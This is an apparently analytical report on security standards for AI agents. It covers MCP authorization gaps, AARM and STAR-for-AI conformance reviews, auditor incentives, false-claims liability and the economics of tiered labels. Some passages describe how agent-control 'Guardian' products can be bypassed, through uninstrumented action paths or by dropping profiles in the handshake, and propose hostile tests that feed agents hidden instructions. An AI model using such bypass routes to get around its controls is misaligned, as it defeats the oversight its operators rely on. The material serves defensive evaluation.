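h₀ = SHA-256(ClientHello ‖ ServerHello)

If the host and the Guardian then exchanged h₀ under a key the attacker did not have, their values would differ if a profile had been deleted, and the session would end. Starting the session record from h₀ would also let an investigator confirm which profiles had been in force.

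Renegotiation, which TLS 1.3 removed, needs the same care. The draft allows a host and a Guardian to repeat the handshake during a session and requires a new component inventory when they do, but its conformance rules do not forbid the host from dropping a profile at that point.

Operators can require profiles now, without waiting for a new version of the standard. They can configure a Guardian with a list of the profiles each agent must declare, and the Guardian will refuse any session that lacks one. This works like HSTS, because the requirement is already stored in the Guardian and does not depend on a message that an attacker may have changed.

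### Optional authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The closest case among agent protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server might offer tools for searching a company's files or sending messages from the company's accounts, and authorization determines who may use those tools.

MCP's first version, released in November 2024, had no rules for authorization. Many early servers were small programs that ran on the same computer as the agent, so there seemed to be little need for them. Developers soon put servers on the internet, as Schiller would have predicted, and the March 2025 version added a section on authorization.

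The protocol's November 2025 version still makes authorization OPTIONAL for every implementation. Those that support it and communicate over the web SHOULD follow the protocol's authorization rules, which build on OAuth 2.1. Servers that run as local programs should instead take their credentials from their environment.

The rules in the optional authorization section are strict. An agent's software MUST use PKCE and MUST refuse to continue if the authorization service does not announce support for it. In the comparable situation, ACS permits a Guardian to refuse but does not require it. But a developer can leave out authorization, avoid all of these requirements, and still have an MCP server.

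Many developers left out authentication. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and its researchers checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 revealed their list of tools without requiring credentials. Trend Micro, another security company, counted 492 exposed servers that month with no client authentication or encryption.

These counts don't show what share of all MCP servers lack protection, because a scan finds servers that respond to requests from anyone and misses those inside company networks. Some open servers are harmless by design, such as one that searches public documentation. A server that lists its tools may also still refuse to run them. Both companies sell security products. But a result of 119 out of 119 is hard to explain by deliberate choice alone.

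Astrix Security instead studied the source code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. It reported in October 2025 that 88% needed credentials for the service behind them, such as an online storage account. About 53% relied on long-lived keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures cover how servers log in to other services, not whether they check their own callers. They show that developers chose the method that took the least work, even though a stolen long-lived key stays useful until someone replaces it.

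All these figures come from 2025, when the authorization rules were only months old. HTTPS adoption also started slowly. Browsers eventually warned people about sites without it, but an agent can connect to an open MCP server without anyone seeing a warning.

### What the options that spread had in common

The figures below come from Report URI's analysis of June 2026, so they all describe the same set of sites.

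| Option | Share of sites | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **HTTPS** | 80% of all sites | Mostly automated certificate services and hosting companies |
| **Post-quantum key exchange** (protects connections against future quantum computers) | 44% of all sites | Cloudflare and Google, by changing a default |
| **DMARC that enforces** | At most 24% of all sites | The domain's owner, who must find every legitimate sender |
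| **CSP, of any strength** | 21% of all sites | The site's owner |
| **CSP that requires "trusted types"** (a strong defense against some script attacks) | 0.2% of sites with a CSP | The site's developers, who may have to rewrite code |
| **Cookies with the `__Host-` prefix** (harder for an attacker to replace) | 0.3% of sites that set cookies | The site's developers, who must rename each cookie |

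The amount of work an option requires from each operator explains most of the order. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, can turn on a new key exchange for all its customers without knowing anything about their business, but it cannot write their script policies, which require that knowledge. Price explains much less, since the cookie prefix is free and only 802 sites use it.

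Report URI attributes the use of optional protections almost entirely to defaults, but its best example also shows the limits of defaults. The number of sites that ask browsers to send error reports rose from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021, and 97% of those sites have the reports sent to Cloudflare, which had switched the feature on. Cloudflare may make good use of the reports, but the increase does not show that the sites' own security teams read any of them.

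Whether a protection gets used also depends on the consequences of leaving it out. HTTPS spread when browsers began to warn visitors about sites without it, and federal agencies enforced DMARC when an order gave them a deadline. IPsec had the strongest wording of all the cases here, but vendors lost nothing by ignoring it. The consequences also have to apply to anyone who uses only a weak form of the protection. Google and Yahoo required a DMARC record but accepted any kind, and half of all records are still set only to monitor.

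By these measures, the request fingerprint in ACS-Audit should spread easily if suppliers switch it on, because it needs no decision from the customer. Signatures could follow once suppliers automate key handling, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. Use of ACS-Provenance will probably resemble that of CSP. A supplier can add the labels, but only the customer knows which data may go to which recipients, and a customer worried about blocking legitimate work may write a rule that permits nearly everything. Narrow credentials pose the same difficulty, since someone has to work out what access each agent needs.

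The makers of popular agent products come closest to the position of browser makers, a small group that could change the rules for everyone because nearly every web visitor used their products. If a widely used coding agent refused by default to connect to remote MCP servers that lack authorization, server developers would have a reason to add it that an optional section of a standard can't give them. Blocking these servers would annoy users who rely on them, so the agent's makers would need to do what Chrome did and start with a warning, at a time when free tools to fix the problem were already available.

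## How claims are checked and what happens when they are false

A buyer can't tell from outside whether an agent product signs its records or sends every tool call to the Guardian, so the buyer has to trust someone else to check. A browser, by contrast, can tell within moments whether a website has a valid certificate. AARM, Errico's specification, has a public program for checking agent products.

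### Aligned and conformant companies

AARM's registry lists companies as either "aligned" or "conformant". A company can declare itself aligned if it works on the security of agents while they run and its product addresses at least one part of the specification. It joins the list by proposing a change to the registry's page on GitHub. To be listed as conformant, a company must submit evidence that its product meets requirements R1 to R6 (Core) or all nine requirements (Extended), and AARM's working group must accept that evidence.

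Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, counted 42 listed companies on 30 April 2026, three of which (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal) were conformant. By early June there were five conformant products and 57 aligned companies. The latest figure comes from Airia (2026), a supplier that announced its own conformance on 3 August and put the worldwide total at fewer than ten. Airia was on the aligned list in June, so at least one company has moved from aligned to conformant, as the program intends.

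About one in twelve listed companies was conformant in June. That is mildly reassuring, since buyers learn nothing from a label that every applicant gets. But the share can also be low because few companies have applied or because many applications are still waiting for review. The number of applications the working group has turned down would be more informative.

### How the review works

AARM's *Conformance Requirements* sets out five steps for a supplier:

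1. Meet every requirement of the level it wants to claim.
2. Complete the testing protocol and compile evidence for each requirement.
3. Take part in the working group's community before submitting.
4. Run the product in production, with real agents doing real work.
5. Submit the evidence and wait up to 14 days for a report.

The supplier must also hold a recognized security certification, such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001, and commit to continued benchmarking.

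In the program's first months, Errico did the interviews personally. Each took half a day, and more than 40 companies were in the working group. An AI agent now does most of this work in about an hour. The supplier connects its own AI client, such as Claude, to a server that AARM's reviewers provide, and the agent asks about each requirement in turn.

Suppose the supplier says its product signs a receipt for every action. The agent asks which system does the signing and who is responsible for it, and requests a screenshot or document. If the supplier has nothing to show, the agent records a "no" and asks for a description of the gap. The server separately rejects vague evidence, in case the agent accepts it. People in the working group then review the submission and make the final decision.

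Errico reports that several suppliers who expected to pass received lists of gaps instead. Such a list is useful even to a supplier that never reapplies. Errico also says the agent catches what human reviewers would catch, but gives no figures. The working group could test this by giving the agent and human reviewers submissions with known faults and counting how many faults each finds.

Stricter questioning can't remove the supplier's control over the evidence. The supplier runs the client, chooses the documents and takes the screenshots. The server can reject a vague answer, but a specific answer with a doctored screenshot looks much like an honest one. The human reviewers see the same evidence, so they may be no better able to detect the deception.

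The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, gets its evidence from how a product behaves. Under its *Conformance Self‐Validation Testing*, a supplier runs the alliance's test tools, which log the results of an official run, on its own product. The alliance's secretariat must confirm the results at least 14 days before the supplier attends an event where products are tested with one another. A supplier could still cheat, but it would have to make a product respond correctly to another company's software.

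### What the review does not test

Neither the five steps nor Errico's account of the interview mentions an attempt to defeat the product. Version 1.0 of the specification refers to a separate testing protocol, which could require such attempts, but the checks published alongside the requirements show only that a feature works when nobody is trying to get around it. For R2, a tester runs a series of actions and confirms that the product takes the earlier ones into account. For R5, the tester generates receipts and confirms that their signatures are valid.

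In Errico's version 1.0, R1 requires that no action bypass the product, which covers every route from the agent to its tools. A screenshot of one blocked action is too little evidence of this, because it doesn't show whether actions can bypass the product by other routes.

The specification recognizes four ways to build a conforming product, one of which adds the checks to the agent's software through a development kit. Version 1.0 warns that this design may miss actions that take a path without them. A product with such a path fails R1, but a reviewer will find the path only by searching for it, and even an honest supplier may not know it exists.

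A short hostile test could cover much of this. A tester would give the agent a shell command that contacts a tool directly, stop the product in the middle of a session, and feed the agent documents with hidden instructions, then count how many forbidden actions took effect. The Cloud Security Alliance, which now hosts AARM, already accepts this kind of evidence elsewhere. When it added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry, it described them as based on quarterly attacks by testers. Repeating the attacks also addresses another gap, since AARM's five steps end with a report and set no expiry date for it, though an agent product can change a great deal in a year.

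### Vanta's position

Vanta, which donated AARM, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Errico worked on AARM there, conducted the early reviews and still leads the technical work. Vanta is also a corporate member of the alliance, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). Campus Technology noted that the announcement included no financial terms or information about whether AARM's governance would change.

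Vanta benefits from the requirement that a conformant company hold a certification such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, because companies buy its software to help them get certified. The requirement isn't evidence of bad faith, since large customers often demand the same certifications anyway. But certification does little to show whether a product can stop an agent, and a body with no financial interest in it might have put that effort into a hostile test.

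Suppliers also have a stake in how claims are reviewed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group* invites companies that build these products to join the group that reviews them, and promises that no single company controls the standard. The same group expects applicants to take part in its community before it considers their claims. Members may therefore judge a competitor, or a colleague who will later judge them. A published rule barring them from such decisions would help, as would publishing each report.

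Errico calls conformant status "independently verified", but AARM's own term, "community-verified", is more accurate. The working group's review is worth more than a self-declaration because the group is not the applicant. It is not third-party certification as ISO/IEC define it, because the group is open to people with a stake in the result. Errico says the aim is for conformant status to carry the weight of an audit run by the alliance, which implies that it did not yet do so in April.

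### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance has another program for checking claims about AI services, called STAR for AI. A company fills in a questionnaire about how its service meets the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas of security. The program has different grades of checking, and the alliance's public registry shows which grade each company has reached.

| Grade | What the company provides | Who checks it |
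|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | The questionnaire | Nobody outside the company |
| **Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge** | The questionnaire | An AI system scores the answers |
| **Level 2** | The questionnaire and a certificate or report under ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 | An AI system scores the answers, and an outside auditor does the work behind the certificate or report |

Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states plainly that Level 1 involves no third-party audit. The badge is easier to misread, because it means that the company's answers reached a passing score on criteria such as completeness, as Cloud Security Alliance explained when it launched the service for AI in November 2025. The scoring system assesses what the company has written about its controls without testing the controls, so a false answer could outscore a true one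 if it is better written.

Companies can also try again. When the alliance introduced the scoring for cloud services in June 2025, members could resubmit as often as they liked and others up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). The tool gives advice on how to improve, so resubmission makes sense if companies use the advice to fix their security. It makes less sense if they only fix the wording. Luck may play a part as well. If a weak questionnaire had a 10% chance of passing each time, independently of the other attempts, the chance of at least one pass in ten would be

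1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Publishing the number of attempts next to the badge would let buyers allow for this.

Level 2 requires an outside auditor. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it. At launch, it required a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* called this an initial version to use while methods for assessing AI developed. *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, also from the Alliance, now lists additional routes through ISO/IEC 27001 alone and through SOC 2. Neither was written for AI, so a buyer should ask how closely the auditor on those routes examined the answers about AI.

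A certificate for a management system covers an organization's way of working, which is less than many buyers assume, and auditors examine only samples of that work. EY CertifyPoint, which certified Amazon Web Services under the alliance's program for cloud services, printed a warning on the certificate that it gives no form of assurance on the organization's performance.

The alliance is working on something closer to a test of controls, but buyers can't rely on it yet. Its Catastrophic Risk Annex to STAR for AI covers cases such as the loss of human oversight and is meant to focus on what assessors can test in live systems. Campus Technology reports that the alliance plans to develop validation methods in the last quarter of 2026, try them out in the first half of 2027 and publish registry entries after that.

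### Assurance levels for AI companies

AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a scale for how much an auditor has to trust what a company says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most advanced models. At AAL-1, the lowest, outsiders test a system for a limited time and with limited access, much as some already do for the leading laboratories. At AAL-4, the highest, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Governments might need AAL-4 before they relied on an AI treaty.

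The levels between these extremes give auditors progressively more access to confidential information, staff and internal systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents can't replace this access, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety and security details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them.

The scale is for model developers, so it doesn't translate directly to a Guardian product, but its central question of what would happen to the verdict if the supplier were lying still applies. For a STAR Level 1 questionnaire, the verdict would be wrong. An AARM review would catch a careless liar but could miss one who prepared good documents. If testers bought the product like any other customer and attacked that copy, the supplier could deceive them only through the product itself.

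Deeper checks cost more and take longer, and a three-person company that makes a free tool for programmers can't pay for continuous auditing. It makes sense to match the depth of the check to the harm an agent could do. But suppliers shouldn't make that choice alone, because one with something to hide would choose the shallowest check available.

### The Gujarat experiment

Access does little good if an auditor would rather not report what they find. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

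Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change these incentives at random. Of 473 plants, 233 joined the new system and 240 stayed with the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
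- other technicians returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The new system, which changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, also led plants to cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

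The experiment changed several things together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a Guardian can withstand an attacker. But the old arrangement in Gujarat closely resembles the usual one in security certification, where the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, so software suppliers are probably also tempted to choose a lenient one.

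AARM escapes part of the problem, because suppliers submit to one working group and cannot shop around for an easier one. It lacks the repeated measurements. These needn't cover every product to be effective. If a false claim is worth G to a supplier, exposure would cost it L, and the chance of exposure is p, then lying pays only when

G > p × L

Suppose a false label brings a supplier $200,000 in sales but would cost it $2 million if exposed. On average, lying then costs more than it brings in if the chance of exposure is above 10%. With fewer than ten conformant products, the Cloud Security Alliance could pick two a year at random and pay an outside team to attack them, which would give each product more than a 20% chance of being tested that year. This would deter false claims only if exposure is expensive, so the alliance would also have to publish failures and remove the label from products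 that fail.

### Payment-card scanners and certified terminals

Online shops that accept payment cards must follow the card industry's security standard, and many must pass regular scans by an approved scanning company. The industry's standards council tests these companies before approving them. The shop picks one from the council's list and pays it.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested six approved scanning services on BuggyCart, an online shop they built with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the shop received certificates while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers also ran a light scan of their own on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have led to a failure. Approved scanners had not necessarily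 passed all of those shops, but the BuggyCart results show how some could have passed.

Scanning companies have to satisfy the council only occasionally, but they are under constant pressure to be lenient because customers who want a certificate quickly can switch to a less strict competitor. Their work therefore needs to be rechecked after they are first approved. BuggyCart is a good model for these checks because the examiner knows exactly which faults are present. A similar test for agents could give assessors a Guardian with planted faults, such as a tool request that arrives with its arguments missing, to show which assessors find them.

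*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two certified card terminals that British shops used widely, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had sensors that were supposed to make the terminal erase its secret keys if anyone opened it. The sensors mostly worked, but the data line between the customer's card and the terminal's processor lay outside the protected area. That line carried the PIN and enough card data to copy the card's magnetic stripe, and on one model an attacker could reach it with a paper clip.

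The evaluators had evidently concentrated on the protected parts, whereas a thief would look for the easiest way to get a PIN. The same mistake is easy to make with agent products. An assessor can confirm that a Guardian's keys, receipts and decisions are all in order without noticing that the agent has a second route to its email account.

The UK banks' payments association had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of products. The government agency that ran the scheme in the UK replied that it had never certified them. "Evaluated" and "certified" meant different things in that scheme, as "aligned" and "conformant" do in AARM, but hardly any shopper or shopkeeper would have known that.

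Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) returned to the case in *How Certification Systems Fail*, comparing banking with the setting of the Ware report, a 1970 study of computer security for the US Department of Defense. The department wanted its computers checked because a leak would harm the department itself. In card payments, a terminal's maker chose and paid the laboratory that tested it, and a bank could often make the customer bear the loss from a fraud by arguing that someone had used the correct PIN. The parties with the most influence over the certificate therefore had the least to lose if it was wrong. A company that buys an agent product is better placed than those cardholders because it can refuse to buy without a test it trusts, but its own customers, whose data the agent handles, usually can't insist on such a test.

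### Penalties under the False Claims Act

Exposure can also lead to legal liability. The US False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. An insider can file a lawsuit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

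In March 2025, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. Defense contractors had to assess themselves against 110 security requirements and report a score. The scoring starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the correct score at −142.

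A score of 104 means the company was missing 6 of the 313 possible points, while a score of −142 means it was missing 252, or about 80%. According to the US Department of Justice, MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government demanded documents about its security. The consultant's check had worked well, but its result went only to the company, so the government kept relying on the old score. The insider who filed the lawsuit received $851,000.

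Two other settlements from 2025 bear on claims about agents.

| Defendant | What the government alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Georgia Tech's research corporation** | It reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, while a laboratory doing defense work had no antivirus software running | $875,000 |
| **Illumina**, a maker of gene-sequencing machines | It sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and falsely represented that the software met cybersecurity standards | $9.8 million |

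Both cases ended without a finding of liability. A supplier could misrepresent the scope of a test, as Georgia Tech was alleged to have done, by testing its Guardian in a demonstration setup where every tool is routed through the checks and then reporting the result as if it described the customer's installation. The Illumina case is the closest of the three to a conformance claim for an agent because it concerned a product and the standards its maker said it met. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

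All three cases began with lawsuits by insiders rather than findings by a certifier or routine inspection, so enforcement depends heavily on someone inside the company who knows the truth and is willing to sue. Enforcement is also slow. Four years passed between MORSECORP's report and its settlement. The US defense certification program now adds outside assessments for some contractors, which should catch some false scores sooner.

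### True claims about a core-only product

These penalties apply to false statements, but a supplier that claims to meet only the core of a standard may be telling the truth. In that case the penalties don't apply, and a better auditor would only confirm the claim.

A claim can still be false because of its wording. The examples below concern a product that meets the June text of ACS-Core and has no optional profile.

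| What the supplier states | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| "Conforms to ACS-Core, version 0.1.0, June 2026 text, with no optional profiles" | Yes, and the buyer can tell what is missing |
| "Conforms to ACS" | Yes, but the buyer can't tell what is missing |
| "Conforms to ACS, so auditors can prove what every request contained" | No, because the core only recommends a fingerprint of the request |
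| "Conforms to ACS and signs every message with ML-DSA-65" | No, because the product lacks ACS-Crypto |

US law can sometimes penalize the second kind of statement. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a clinic that billed a public health program for counseling without disclosing that some of its counselors lacked the required qualifications. The court held that such a half-truth can count as a false claim if it omits a violation of a requirement that matters to the government's decision to pay. So if a federal contract requires signed records, a supplier that bills for "ACS-conformant agent control" without providing them may be liable. If the contract requires only conformance to ACS, the supplier has met that requirement even without signed records.

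Outside government contracts, the Federal Trade Commission can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, as it did in 2014 against the privacy-seal company TRUSTe. A private buyer can sue over a misrepresentation. Both would have a stronger case against a supplier that advertised protections it lacked than against one that used the standard's name without saying which protections it had.

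AARM's website states that conformant products address all eleven threat classes, which is more than Core covers. A supplier that copies this statement into a bid is making that promise itself. Airia's announcement states that AARM conformance certifies that its gateway intercepts every action an agent initiates. A customer can test that claim, but the announcement doesn't say whether the product reached Core or Extended, so the customer can't tell whether the review covered narrow credentials.

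A buyer can remove much of this ambiguity by asking a yes-or-no question in writing, such as "Does the product issue a separate, limited credential for each action?" A supplier that answers "yes" without having the feature has made a false statement, even if the feature is part of an optional profile.

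## What a buyer can learn from a tiered label

A buyer can find out what a product lacks by asking the right question in writing. Most buyers start with less information, often just the name of a standard on a product page. In economic theory, even that can be enough, because buyers can infer what the product lacks from what the seller leaves out.

### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie but may stay silent or state only a minimum. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with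 no label is presumably empty.

The same reasoning can apply across a whole market. Suppose four suppliers sell Guardians that conform to ACS, with none, two, four and all six of the optional profiles, and each profile is worth $10,000 to a buyer. If no supplier discloses its profiles, buyers will pay for the average of three, or $30,000 on top of the price of the core alone. The supplier with six profiles can get $60,000 by listing them, so it does. The other three now average two profiles, so the supplier with four lists them and gets $40,000 instead of $20,000. The supplier with two then does the same, and buyers can infer that the supplier that lists nothing has no profiles.

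Economists call this "unraveling", as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misreport them. The buyer does best by being extremely skeptical, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything. If markets worked this way, a law against lying would be enough to get suppliers to list their profiles.

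"Conforms to ACS" means that a product has at least the core, so a buyer should assume that it has only the core.

### Where the argument fails

The argument needs several conditions, and most of them fail when buyers see only one name.

- **Buyers notice the silence.** Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect that the seller is withholding something. A buyer who has never heard of ACS-Provenance won't notice that a product page leaves it out.
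- **The seller has the information, and buyers know it.** Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list this as an assumption. But a supplier may honestly not know whether an agent can reach a tool without passing the Guardian, so its silence may only mean that it never looked.
- **Disclosure is free.** This is also on Duke's list. Naming a profile costs almost nothing, but showing that it works takes testing.
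- **Buyers can check the statement.** Grossman's sellers state the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world doesn't qualify, because it isn't specific enough to check, and neither does "secure agent control".
- **Buyers want the same thing.** When a firm doesn't know its audience's preferences, silence may be the safer choice. A bank might pay more for labels of origin, while a programmer might expect them to block useful commands.

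Grossman also considered qualities that are too costly to describe or verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a maker of bad cars can't afford that promise. A Guardian's supplier could likewise promise to pay whenever a forbidden action takes effect. The insurance behind AIUC-1 is a step in this direction.

But in Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. A Guardian's failures also depend on the policy its customer writes, so the supplier would want to exclude losses caused by bad policies from its warranty. Buyers would then have to read the exclusions as carefully as they would otherwise have to read the list of profiles.

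### When a supplier will add a profile

A small model shows how much depends on whether buyers can see the difference. Let c be the cost of building and maintaining a profile, divided by the number of customers. A share s of customers can tell that the product has the profile and will pay p more for it. The others pay nothing extra. Adding the profile pays only if

s × p > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that ACS-Provenance costs the supplier $4,000 per customer and that a buyer who understands it would pay $10,000 more. The supplier then needs s to be above 4,000 / 10,000, or 40%.

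To count towards s, a buyer has to know that ACS has profiles, find out which ones the product has, and understand what they do. Say half of buyers know about the profiles, half of those obtain the product's list, and 60% of those understand it:

s = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

The profile then earns the supplier $1,500 per customer but costs $4,000, so the supplier leaves it out, even though informed buyers value it at $10,000. A supplier without the profile looks just as good to 85% of buyers as one with it.

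Now suppose the standard's owners ban the bare name, so that every product page has to show either "ACS-Core only" or "ACS-Core + Provenance". The two names make it obvious that products differ. Perhaps 90% of buyers notice, and none of them has to hunt for a list:

s = 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54

The profile now earns $5,400 per customer, and the supplier adds it. Only the rule about names has changed.

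The last factor, understanding, is hard to improve. LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018) reports that 40% of UK residents said they didn't know the meaning of the EU Flower, Europe's most widely recognized eco-label. Suppliers may not want to help. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects that only some buyers know about, and finds that the firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of buyers is unaware. A supplier that advertises its protection against false origins would similarly warn customers of its core-only product about a risk they hadn't considered.

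A few large buyers could change the result. If the informed 15% are banks that would each pay $40,000 more, s × p is $6,000, which is enough for the supplier to build the profile. It may then also give the profile to smaller customers, since the work is already done. A buyer that refuses any product without the profile has even more influence, because the supplier would lose the whole sale.

### One level or several

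Better names help buyers tell products apart, but a standard's owners still have to decide how many levels to have. Most of the theory on this is about environmental labels.

*A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) models a market in which buyers can't judge a product's environmental quality even after using it. Improving quality costs some producers more than others. The label's sponsor can set one strict standard, one easy standard, or two levels.

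Adding an easy level can force the sponsor to relax the top one, because producers that could meet the strict standard may settle for the easier label if it is profitable enough. In the model, each point of strictness in the lower level reduces the highest standard the sponsor can set for the top level by one point.

In a simplified example with 100 producers, the strict standard on its own could require 10 points of improvement, which only the low-cost producers can manage. Everyone can manage 3 points. If a 3-point level is also offered, the top level can require only 10 − 3 = 7 points.

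| Label | Total if 60 producers have low costs | Total if 40 producers have low costs |
|---|---|---|
| **One strict level** | 60 × 10 = 600 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| **Two levels** | 60 × 7 + 40 × 3 = 540 | 40 × 7 + 60 × 3 = 460 |
| **One easy level** | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 |

The extra level lowers total quality when most producers could have met the strict standard, and raises it when most could not. *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019), the published version of the paper, adds that several levels work best when producers' costs differ widely.

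A decent test for whether a protection belongs in the core of an agent standard is whether nearly every supplier can add it easily. The request fingerprint in ACS-Audit meets this test, so making it optional mostly lets capable suppliers skip it. Labels of origin do not, because many products would need a new design to produce useful ones. If the core required them, suppliers of those products might not adopt the standard at all.

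A label's levels also depend on what its sponsor wants. In the model, an environmental group wants the largest total improvement, while an industry association wants the largest total profit. The association chooses several levels in more situations than the group does. When it offers two, it makes the lower one weaker than the high-cost producers would like, because a weak basic product competes less with the expensive one. ACS began among companies that sell controls for agents, which gives a buyer reason to ask for a technical explanation whenever an inexpensive protection is optional, though it doesn't show that those companies kept the core weak to limit competition.

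Competition between labels can also lower quality. Fischer and Lyon's earlier paper, *Competing Environmental Labels*, found that an environmental group's label can do more good alone than alongside an industry label, even if both labels are always accurate. In the later model, competition between two sponsors that both offer several levels always produces less improvement than the group's label would alone. Agent suppliers can already choose between ACS, AARM and AIUC-1, so a standard that moves a protection into its core risks losing suppliers to the others.

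In *Green, greener, greenest*, by contrast, Li and van 't Veld (2015) conclude that industry sponsors are indifferent to the number of levels and that environmental groups gain from extra levels only if buyers' preferences are skewed in a particular way. Fischer and Lyon attribute the difference to Li and van 't Veld's assumption that greener production costs every firm the same. They assume instead that costs differ between firms, which fits agent products better because a large platform can add signatures far more easily than a three-person company can.

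In these models, buyers read the levels correctly. In *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, Ansink and Klapwijk (2026) doubt that real buyers do. Suppose two products score 0.18 and 0.22 for environmental quality. If a new level starts at 0.20, the second product moves up a color, and buyers may overpay for the small difference.

Ansink and Klapwijk also ran an experiment in which 619 Americans chose between trash bags with environmental labels. Some saw only red and green labels, and others also saw a yellow level in between. With the yellow level, fewer people used price to guess how environmentally friendly a product was (27.8%, compared with 42.8%), and the green label became more attractive. But people who saw all three colors valued yellow nearly as much as green (0.71 compared with 0.82, on a scale where red was 0).

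The purchases were hypothetical, and trash bags are very different from security software. But if buyers of agent products react the same way, a supplier at a middle level would gain little by moving up to the top level.

### What happened with real labels

Browsers once showed the company name for websites with Extended Validation certificates, which was a large real-world test of whether people notice a mark of extra checking. In a 2007 laboratory study by Jackson and colleagues, the indicator did not significantly help 27 people tell real websites from fake ones. Participants who had read the browser's instructions were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as real.

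Google's researchers later removed the indicator for some Chrome users and found that most measures of their behavior didn't differ from those of other users (Thompson et al., *The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019). They also tried 14 variations on how browsers display a site's identity, and none significantly improved people's understanding. The indicator could mislead even people who did look at it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as a well-known payments company, and got a genuine certificate for it.

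Milgrom's condition failed here, because hardly anyone noticed when the company name was missing. Professional buyers will probably notice omissions more often than people logging in to a bank, since they have more time and often a checklist. But they can notice a missing profile only if the checklist mentions it.

A label can also attract untrustworthy sellers. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare sites that had the seal with the rest of a list of more than 500,000 popular sites. He found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

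Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* attributes adverse selection to certification without substantial checking. A site that visitors already trust gains little from a seal, while a dubious one gains a lot, so if both can get it easily, the dubious site has more reason to apply. The difference between certified and uncertified sites held up when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

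TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. This doesn't really answer the study, because a program can improve every site that joins and still attract sites that are worse, as a group, than those that stay away.

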